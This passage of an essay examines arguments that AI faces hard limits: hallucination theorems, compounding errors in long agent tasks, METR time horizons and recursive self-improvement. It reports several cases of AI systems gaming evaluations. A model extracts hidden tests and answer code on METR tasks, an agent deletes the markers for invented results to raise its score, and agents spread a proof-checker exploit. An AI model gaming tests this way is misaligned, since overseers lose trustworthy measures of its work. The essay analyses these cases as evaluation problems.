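The proof is valid, but it makes the truth depend on what the models say, and facts such as the boiling point of water or the capital of Peru don't depend on that. Xu and colleagues have shown that no model can learn every computable function from examples, and if human thought is computable, no person can either. They acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model that can get extra information from a database or a tool.

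Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* why errors on infinitely many questions may not matter. Suppose only one question in a billion is longer than a million characters. A model that was right about every shorter question and wrong about every longer one would make infinitely many different errors, but users would see an error only once in a billion questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as we like, even when Xu and colleagues' theorem holds. They conclude that if a model hallucinates often, the cause must be its data or its training.

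Their theorem isn't much of a practical guide either, because it assumes nothing about patterns in the truth, so the amount of data needed could be astronomically large. But it does separate two claims that people often confuse: that a model is wrong about some input, and that it is unreliable on the inputs that matter. The first is true of nearly everything, including textbooks. The second depends on which questions people ask and how much harm a mistake does. A medical model that was wrong about a single drug would get very few of the possible questions wrong, but it could still kill people if doctors prescribed that drug every day.

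*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies how often a generator must be wrong, rather than whether it is ever wrong. In this theory, an algorithm tries to produce valid strings from an unknown language, and it may keep making errors forever as long as its error rate stays below a given limit. The paper proves that a higher limit lets algorithms handle more collections of languages. For some collections no limit is high enough, because an adversary can ensure that the algorithm never produces a correct string. This is a worst-case result, and users rarely behave like such an adversary.

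### A theorem with conditions

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes a different argument, which concerns how a model combines what it knows. He pictures the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some partial knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

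- It reports the parts' knowledge truthfully.
- It creates no more confidence than that knowledge supports.
- It keeps every relevant part involved.
- It gives the best answer the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that when the parts compete to assert the same fact, no way of combining them can have all four properties. He proves related results for parts that give probabilities and for a simplified transformer. When the parts' forecasts of the next token disagree, the combined forecast can be more confident than the separate forecasts justify.

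The title overstates what the theorem proves. Karpowicz says the theorem shows that the model ends up more confident than its parts justify, not that its answer must be false. He adds that the amount of excess confidence depends on how we divide the model into parts. The theorem also doesn't apply when the parts aren't competing. One of his examples is a question about trade talks between two countries, where the model has no information about the outcome. It could reply that the countries were negotiating but that it can't give the result. He calls this reply truthful but possibly irritating, and I think most people would happily accept it.

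### Errors from training and grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more useful explanation. Three of the four work at OpenAI. They first consider a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. They show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, and put this in a formula:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

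Here err is the probability that the model produces an error. The term err_iiv is how often the model is wrong when we use it to classify statements as valid or invalid, on a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities at that threshold are from the real frequencies.

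Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. If all the statements are about birthdays missing from the training text, the judge can only guess, so err_iiv is about a half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A well-calibrated base model that states such birthdays will therefore almost always be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often this happens. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This relies on Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new.

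Some errors have causes other than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few chunks, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled out the word and counted one D.

The bound applies to calibrated models, so a model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, except for base models. Their system isn't very useful, and a better one would need to identify which of its answers are doubtful.

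Companies train models further after the first stage, and this could teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

They propose that the instructions state a confidence threshold t and that each wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 60% sure then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points if it answers, so it should abstain. Under the usual scoring, its expected score is 0.6 points, so it should guess. People can change tests and training in this way, so the tendency to guess when unsure is not a theoretical barrier, though a model can be confidently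 wrong under any scoring system.

### Other architectures

The limit on a single pass comes from the decision to process all positions in parallel. Recurrent networks, which were common before transformers, update an internal state after each token, so they take more sequential steps as the input gets longer. They are also slower to train, which is a large part of why developers moved away from them. A developer who needed more sequential work in each pass could bring back some recurrence, but this would slow training.

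Genewein and colleagues think progress with current methods may run into natural limits by the end of the decade. They also list paradigm shifts, meaning new kinds of AI system, as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. The theorems about TC⁰ would not apply to a sufficiently different design, and they don't apply to a transformer that can write a long chain of thought. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers every computable model that learns only from examples, but it rules out only perfection on every possible task.

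We can't tell from these results how well a particular model will do its job. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between formal results and the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. Even a model that has learned the right algorithm may apply it correctly only some of the time, so developers still have to test it.

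## Do accumulating errors rule out long autonomous work?

Even a system that knows the right method can slip while applying it, and a long task gives it more chances to slip. In talks from 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, turned this into an argument against language models. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the model never gets back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

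P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that such models were doomed to fail on long answers without a major redesign. The formula also applies to the steps of an agent's work. If 1% of steps go wrong, the agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is right, but the argument holds only if every step has the same chance of error regardless of what happened before, a single error ruins the task, and the system never notices an error and repairs it.

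Even if all this were true, the formula would set a maximum task length only if the error rate e could not fall below some value above zero, and the formula implies no such limit. An agent has an even chance of completing about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 690 at 0.1%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows a task ten times as long.

Repairing errors makes a bigger difference. If an agent makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction c of those errors, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 99% of errors repaired, it completes 1,000 steps 90% of the time. Hardly any programmers write a long program without a mistake, so they run it, see what breaks and fix it.

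Agents can do this too, to some extent. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), compares transcripts of failed runs by an older and a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, whereas the older one tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. But agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback, where an error may produce no visible sign.

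One error can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, although writing a chain of thought reduced it. So an agent that never removes mistakes from its notes could do worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because the formula assumes errors are independent.

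### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers faced the same problem with the first electronic computers, whose valves often failed. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann published a way to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Several copies of each part do the same work, and other parts take a majority vote and pass on the result. The voting parts can fail too, so von Neumann repeated the votes throughout the machine to stop errors from building up. He showed that if the error rate of each part is below a threshold, adding copies can make the whole machine as reliable as we like.

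Suppose three copies of a system each make an error on 1% of steps, and the vote counting itself is reliable. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies of it would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. An agent that used this vote at every step would complete 1,000 steps 74% of the time, compared with once in 23,000 attempts without voting. With five copies, it would succeed 99% of the time.

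These figures hold only if the copies make errors independently. Three copies of one language model have the same parameters and training, so a question that misleads one may well mislead all of them. If one step in a thousand misleads every copy, voting cannot raise the success rate on 1,000 steps above 37%. A different kind of check, such as running the program or measuring the part, may catch errors that more copies would miss.

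### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied redundancy to the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles on which Apple's researchers had seen reasoning models collapse. They used twenty disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Their system had three parts:

- A separate agent made each move. It received the current position and returned one move and the position that followed.
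- Several agents answered the same step, and the system accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other.
- The system threw away responses with warning signs, such as unusual length or the wrong format, because a model that has got confused about the format has often got confused about the move as well.

The system made every move correctly. Arithmetic shows why voting works so well here. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. The wrong answer is then the first to lead by k votes with probability 1/(1 + 99ᵏ). If k is 3, this happens about once in 970,000 steps, and a run of a million steps succeeds about a third of the time. If k is 4, it happens about once in 96 million steps, and the run succeeds 99% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a million-step task needs just a few more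 votes per step than a thousand-step task to be equally reliable.

Meyerson and colleagues agree with LeCun that a single model working alone will almost surely fail at some point if it has to get every step right. Their result shows that this is not true of a system built around the model, even when the model itself has not improved.

But the Tower of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. The researchers knew in advance how to divide the task and could tell each agent the strategy. Everything an agent needs fits into a few lines, however many moves came before. Each step has one correct answer, so the system can easily count votes. If ten agents each draft the next paragraph of a legal contract, they will produce ten different paragraphs, and someone has to judge which is best.

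Work that takes people a long time usually requires remembering more of what happened earlier than the Tower of Hanoi does. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its latest measurements, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Moves in the Tower of Hanoi also depend on earlier ones, but the current position of the disks shows everything a solver needs to know about them.

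Isolating each step prevents old mistakes from confusing the model, but an agent that sees only the current position has no way to discover that an earlier move was wrong. If a mistake gets past the vote, the later agents will carry on from it. *LEAD*, a 2026 paper, calls this problem a "no-recovery bottleneck" in its title. It tested step isolation on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

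### METR's time horizons

Software projects are closer to ordinary work than puzzles are. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete.

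The figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, except the last, which comes from The Decoder.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

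The horizon grew about 180-fold in just under three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every five months. A fixed error rate could not produce this growth, so the agents must have either made fewer errors or recovered from more of them.

Doubling times are more certain than individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the human time by the same factor also may not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly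 rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a version of LeCun's formula fitted METR's first results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

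S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work properly therefore has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks if we need more reliability. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for a success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.322 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. Ord tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. He considered the resulting ratio of 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

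Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much less well. Its 50% horizon in METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes. The agent failed more short tasks than the model predicts, and did better on long ones than its record on short ones would suggest.

Some of this gap may come from poor measurement. In a March 2026 note, METR explained that errors in the human times would tend to push 80% horizons down and the best models' 50% horizons up. One correction lowers the 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. For Opus 4.5, a 30% cut would lower the predicted 80% horizon to 65 minutes, and a 60% cut would lower it to 37. The measured 80% horizon would probably rise as well, so the prediction could match it only if the error were near the top of METR's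 range.

The choice of curve matters a lot to anyone who needs high reliability. On Ord's model, Opus 4.5 would have a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Extending METR's type of curve through the two measured points instead gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them properly would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Ord has since changed his mind. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), he concluded in February 2026 that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. That would be encouraging for long autonomous work, since an agent that got through the first few hours without failing would be less likely to fail in the next few.

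Zhao argues that horizon curves can't establish this. For example, suppose an agent faces an equal mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. Its half-life is 16 hours on easy tasks and 1 hour on hard ones, and its risk of failure is constant within each task. It succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks. If its risk were also constant across the whole mixture, it would succeed at 28% of four-hour tasks and under 1% of sixteen-hour tasks. It actually succeeds at 45% and 25%, because nearly all its long successes are on easy tasks. The overall risk therefore appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

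Repeated runs can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if the risk rises, it is shorter. Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model whose risk clearly fell. For all five leading models in the original set of tasks, runs from different batches pointed to a rising risk.

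This result is fragile, however. In METR's newer set of tasks, only three of five leading models showed a rising risk in the same comparison, and none of ten models did when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If long tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest, the data would also show a rising risk. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths.

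The repeated runs also show that failures are often not random. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the compounding-error argument were right, nearly all the tasks would show mixed results. Accumulating errors were evidently not a serious problem on the tasks GPT-5 always completed. Voting among copies would not help with the tasks it always failed, because the agent lacks some ability they require. Those tasks need a better model, a new tool or a person who can help.

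### Where the measurements run out

Most of METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder points out that only five of its 228 tasks are that long. When METR introduced the newer task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's own staff have warned against putting too much weight on the latest results.

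Cheating makes the figures still less certain. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The 50% horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

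| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success would overstate how much useful work the model can do, because a program that merely passes the tests is useless to a customer who needs it to work. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Either way, the cheating is a reason not to leave the model unsupervised.

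METR's tasks also differ from real jobs in ways that METR acknowledges and Witkin emphasises in *Against the METR graph*. A computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, and very few penalise a single mistake. The last difference matters most here, because an agent can't repair a mistake that has already done irreversible damage. It can rewrite a faulty program repeatedly on a test server, but it can't recall a payment to the wrong account or unsend a confidential file.

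Figures from inside AI companies are much lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's chart puts the equivalent figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The company and METR figures also aren't directly comparable, because METR times people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the gap is too big for this difference to explain fully.

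METR has begun to test models on harder kinds of work, and on 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

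This pattern fits the idea that agents need feedback to repair their errors. An agent can recover from a bug because the program crashes, but it may work for days on a bad research idea before finding the problem. People have the same difficulty, and deal with it by asking colleagues, running small trials and setting deadlines for giving up. Whether agents can learn to do this well is uncertain, but no theorem rules it out. Accumulating errors are therefore a practical bottleneck, and probably a severe one in work where feedback is slow or mistakes are irreversible.

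### Does autonomy require goals of one's own?

A time horizon measures how well an agent pursues a goal that somebody else gave it. In a 2022 paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that a real agent must also have goals of its own. An organism's goals come from its need to continually rebuild its own body to stay alive.

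Having goals lets an organism see its surroundings as affordances, which are opportunities or obstacles for whatever it is trying to do. Someone who needs to open a tin of paint will see a screwdriver as a lever, and someone in a draughty room might use it to wedge a window shut. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that nobody could list all the uses of a screwdriver in advance, since they depend on every situation and purpose that might arise, and no rule generates the next use from the previous ones. They think an algorithm can only work within a space of possibilities defined beforehand. They conclude that only organisms can find and exploit truly new affordances, and that AGI is impossible within the current algorithmic approach.

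Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are right that nobody can list every use of an object, but a program may not need such a list. A language model has no list of the sentences it can produce, yet it regularly produces sentences nobody has written before. A robot that can move its arm in any direction can use a screwdriver as a lever even if its designers never thought of that use. The robot's possible movements are fixed in advance, but so are the possible contractions of a person's muscles, and people still find new uses for things. To conclude from the lack of a complete list that no algorithm can find new uses, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would have to show that a general method of trying things out must miss uses that an organism would find.

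GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is an awkward case for them. METR provided intermediate submissions so that an agent could check its progress, and the model used them to get at the hidden tests, which looks like finding a new use for a familiar object. They could reply that the model's training data probably described similar tricks, and that it pursued a high score only because its developers had trained it to. Both points are plausible, but people also learn tricks from others and get their basic drives from evolution.

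Practical autonomy doesn't require self-made goals or unlimited inventiveness. A company that wants an agent to run a warehouse for a year will set the goal itself. The agent needs to work out smaller goals along the way, such as finding a new supplier when the old one closes, and to improvise about as well as a human manager would. Most employees pursue goals that their employers set, and we still consider them able to work independently. So if Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are right about where goals must come from, that would matter for whether we should call a machine an agent in the full sense, but it wouldn't limit how long the machine could work unaided.

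Their claim about affordances is different because it predicts a failure that researchers could observe. After a model's training had ended, researchers could invent tools and materials with unfamiliar properties, put the model in a simulated workshop, and set problems it could solve only by using some object in a way nobody had described. They would need to keep the problems secret, change them often and give the same ones to people. If models kept failing while their scores on other long tasks rose, that would strongly support the argument from biology. If they caught up with people, new affordances would no longer be a reason to think machines are limited. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are already some evidence that models can catch up, though the games allow far fewer actions than a real workshop.

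A test for goals is harder to devise. Researchers could leave an agent running for months without instructions and see whether it took up projects, kept to them and dropped them for good reasons. If it did, a critic could still trace those projects back to its training. Unless Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman can name a behaviour that a machine without goals of its own could never show, this part of their argument gives no basis for predicting what machines will be able to do.

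## Can an AI system build one more capable than itself?

An agent that could work unaided for months might design its own successor. If the successor were better at designing AI, it could produce an even better one, and AI might then improve much faster than people alone could improve it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. This process could not start if a machine could only build things simpler than itself.

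Ordinary machines usually make things simpler than themselves, which makes that limit seem plausible. A factory that makes car doors, for example, is much more complicated than a car door. In lectures in the late 1940s, von Neumann accepted that this is normal for simple machines, but he argued that machines above a certain level of complexity can make things at least as complicated as themselves.

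### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines

Von Neumann imagined a machine with three parts and a tape:

- A constructor reads a coded description on the tape and builds whatever it describes.
- A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
- A controller runs the constructor and then the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine.

If the tape describes these three parts, the machine builds a complete copy of itself. The copier duplicates the tape, so the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another description, and so on forever. Biologists later discovered that cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions and as something to copy.

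Suppose the tape also describes an extra arm. The machine has no such arm, but its offspring will have one and will pass the longer tape on to its own offspring. So a machine can build something more complicated than itself. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some threshold of complexity can only produce simpler ones, while above it complexity can grow from one generation to the next. According to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), von Neumann took up self-reproduction because he was looking for machines that could get past this "complexity barrier".

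Something still has to write the longer tape. In evolution, random copying errors change the tape and natural selection keeps the helpful changes, but this process is slow. Hall also points out that a mind able to build its equal may not be able to improve without limit. Chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and he thinks the average human mind might fall just short of the level needed for unlimited self-improvement.

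### Can computation create information?

Information theory seems to rule out a machine that writes a better tape for itself. Let M be some unknown fact about the world, D the data a system has about it, and Y anything the system computes from D. The data-processing inequality states that

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If a blurred photograph of a number plate fits eight different plates equally well, software can draw any of the eight sharply, but it can't work out which one was on the car.

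A similar rule applies to Kolmogorov complexity. A program is a description of its output, so the output's complexity can't be much greater than the program's length. An AI that designs a successor without outside input is a program, so the successor can be only slightly more complex than the original.

Both results are correct, but complexity doesn't measure ability. A million random digits have very high complexity but are useless, and a machine could make its successor more complex just by adding random bits. Legg's theorem does show that powerful predictors must be complex, but the complexity of a large language model may already be trillions of bits.

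DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero shows how ability can grow without new information. It started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network gave each move a probability and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program used these estimates to guide a search through several hundred continuations, which usually found a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, training adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the search results and the game's outcome. The improved network then made later searches more effective. After about four hours on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

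Everything AlphaZero learned about chess already followed from the rules, which fit on a few pages. Its training did the calculations that made this knowledge usable. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives an example that amounts to looking for a prize in a row of boxes. With 1,024 boxes, finding the prize takes 10 bits of information. The boxes contain all 10 bits throughout the search, but the searcher has none before opening a box and 5.5 on average after opening half of them. More work gives the searcher more usable information without adding any to the boxes.

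Much of AI research is like this. For example, whether a new algorithm runs faster on a particular chip follows from the algorithm and the chip's design, and a system can find out by running the algorithm on that chip.

The objection does hold for facts that only observation can supply. Reasoning from existing books can't reveal how many cod are in the North Sea this year, or whether a new drug damages the liver of one patient in ten thousand. If two theories predict the same data, thinking harder about that data can't settle which is true. But a machine can read instruments and run experiments, and people depend on observation just as much. Waiting for new data can slow a machine down, but the data-processing inequality doesn't prevent it from becoming more capable than its maker.

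### Training on a model's own output

Language models can write endless text, so an obvious shortcut is to train the next model on it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained only on such text degrade over successive generations, which they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second version on text written by the first, and continued in this way. Rare words and facts disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

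Zenil and colleagues use a simple model to show why diversity disappears. Each generation draws N samples from the previous one and treats the frequencies in that sample as the truth, so anything missing from one sample is lost for good. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random draws differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 100 samples each time, only 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations.

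Keeping the real data prevents errors from growing without limit when models train on synthetic data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of training successive generations of models. When each generation's synthetic data replaced the old data, errors kept growing. When they added the synthetic data to everything collected before, including the original human data, errors stayed bounded. For a simple statistical model, they proved that adding data this way keeps the error to at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models and image generators.

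The error can keep falling towards zero even as the share of real data does, if the share shrinks slowly enough. In another of Zenil and colleagues' models, each generation is a mixture of its predecessor and the real distribution. If the real share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1% of its original size after 99 generations and keeps falling. If the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

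A model can avoid collapse without improving. Zenil and colleagues prove that a model trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output can at best become an exact copy of the predecessor. Improvement requires some independent standard for what counts as better, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker, a stopwatch or an experiment. People don't have to supply this standard. AlphaZero generated all its own games, but the rules determined who won.

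Zenil and colleagues claim in their subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity, meaning runaway technological growth, "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". They use "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building and testing explicit models such as programs, equations or causal theories. They tested 26 language models with up to 35 billion parameters on predicting digits generated by short programs. A predictor that gives a simple digit-counting method a weight of one tenth can never fall more than 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) behind that method. None of the models stayed within this bound after 24 digits. The best was 4.5 bits behind and the median was 36.5. So these models don't closely approximate Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction.

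But Zenil and colleagues call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". A neural network that builds and tests explicit models counts as doing symbolic model synthesis, and they think developers of leading systems such as GPT-6 Astra have already adopted such methods. Their argument is good against a model that learns only by imitating itself, but it doesn't apply to an agent that writes a program, runs it and keeps the version that works.

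Developers want synthetic data partly because human text is running short. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that developers have got around the shortage in mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning, because feedback there is fast. In biology, feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive, so the shortage could last longer. Genewein and colleagues add that developers can use extra computation to improve a model's answers and then train the next model on them, much as AlphaZero did with its search. If the supply of such data can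 grow as fast as computing power, the shortage may only slow progress, but they treat this as an open question.

### Can a machine tell whether it has improved?

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a system that uses proofs to determine when to rewrite its own code. While doing its ordinary work, it searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe its code, hardware, environment and goal. If it proves that a rewrite would serve the goal better than continuing to search, it makes the change. It can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs.

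Genewein and colleagues mention two weaknesses of the design: it needs complete knowledge of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit it. Some beneficial changes cannot be proved beneficial. It is especially hard for the machine to approve a successor that will act on whatever the successor can prove from the same axioms. To trust all those future proofs in advance, the machine would have to show that the axioms never lead to a falsehood. That would prove the axioms consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

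The difficulty disappears if the machine can rely on strong evidence instead of proof, as AI developers already do when they test a new model. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues applied this idea in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own software and keeps the versions that score well. Its score on a set of SWE-bench problems rose from 20% to 50%, although the language model inside it stayed the same. The experiment also showed a risk of using tests this way, because in one case the agent raised its score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results.

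Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the evaluation problem. A system under strong pressure to score well will exploit any flaw in the test, so progress could stall or go in a useless direction. Once AI is better than people at a task, people also find it harder to judge the results. Even automatic proof checkers are reliable only if their software is sound. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents.

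Some of the agents at the conference warned the others about the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Genewein and colleagues take this as a sign that AI could help police other AI, although the agents might also collude. Developers can use AI to generate new tests, or choose open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where success is harder to fake but feedback is slower. Nobody yet knows how to test general ability that is far above the human level. But checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and no theorem implies that evaluation must fail.

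### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed that AI might be unable to go beyond human concepts. Today's models learn mostly from text, in which people have already turned the world into words and symbols. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because an agent with experience is needed to connect symbols to physical reality. He calls this limit the abstraction barrier.

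Genewein and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. On this view, the high test scores of today's models show mastery of human ideas but give little reason to expect new ones.

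The thought experiment is less decisive than it seems. Getting from medieval physics to relativity took thousands of people several centuries, and they had to build instruments and run experiments. A fair comparison would let many copies of the AI work for a long time with a laboratory.

There is also some evidence that machines can form concepts of their own. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, who then did better on related puzzles. Lerchner could reply that people had already reduced chess to pieces and squares, whereas a scientist has to decide what to measure. But he would still need to show why a machine with cameras and a laboratory couldn't learn to do this. No experiment has confirmed his claim about experience, which depends on a disputed philosophical view of the mind.

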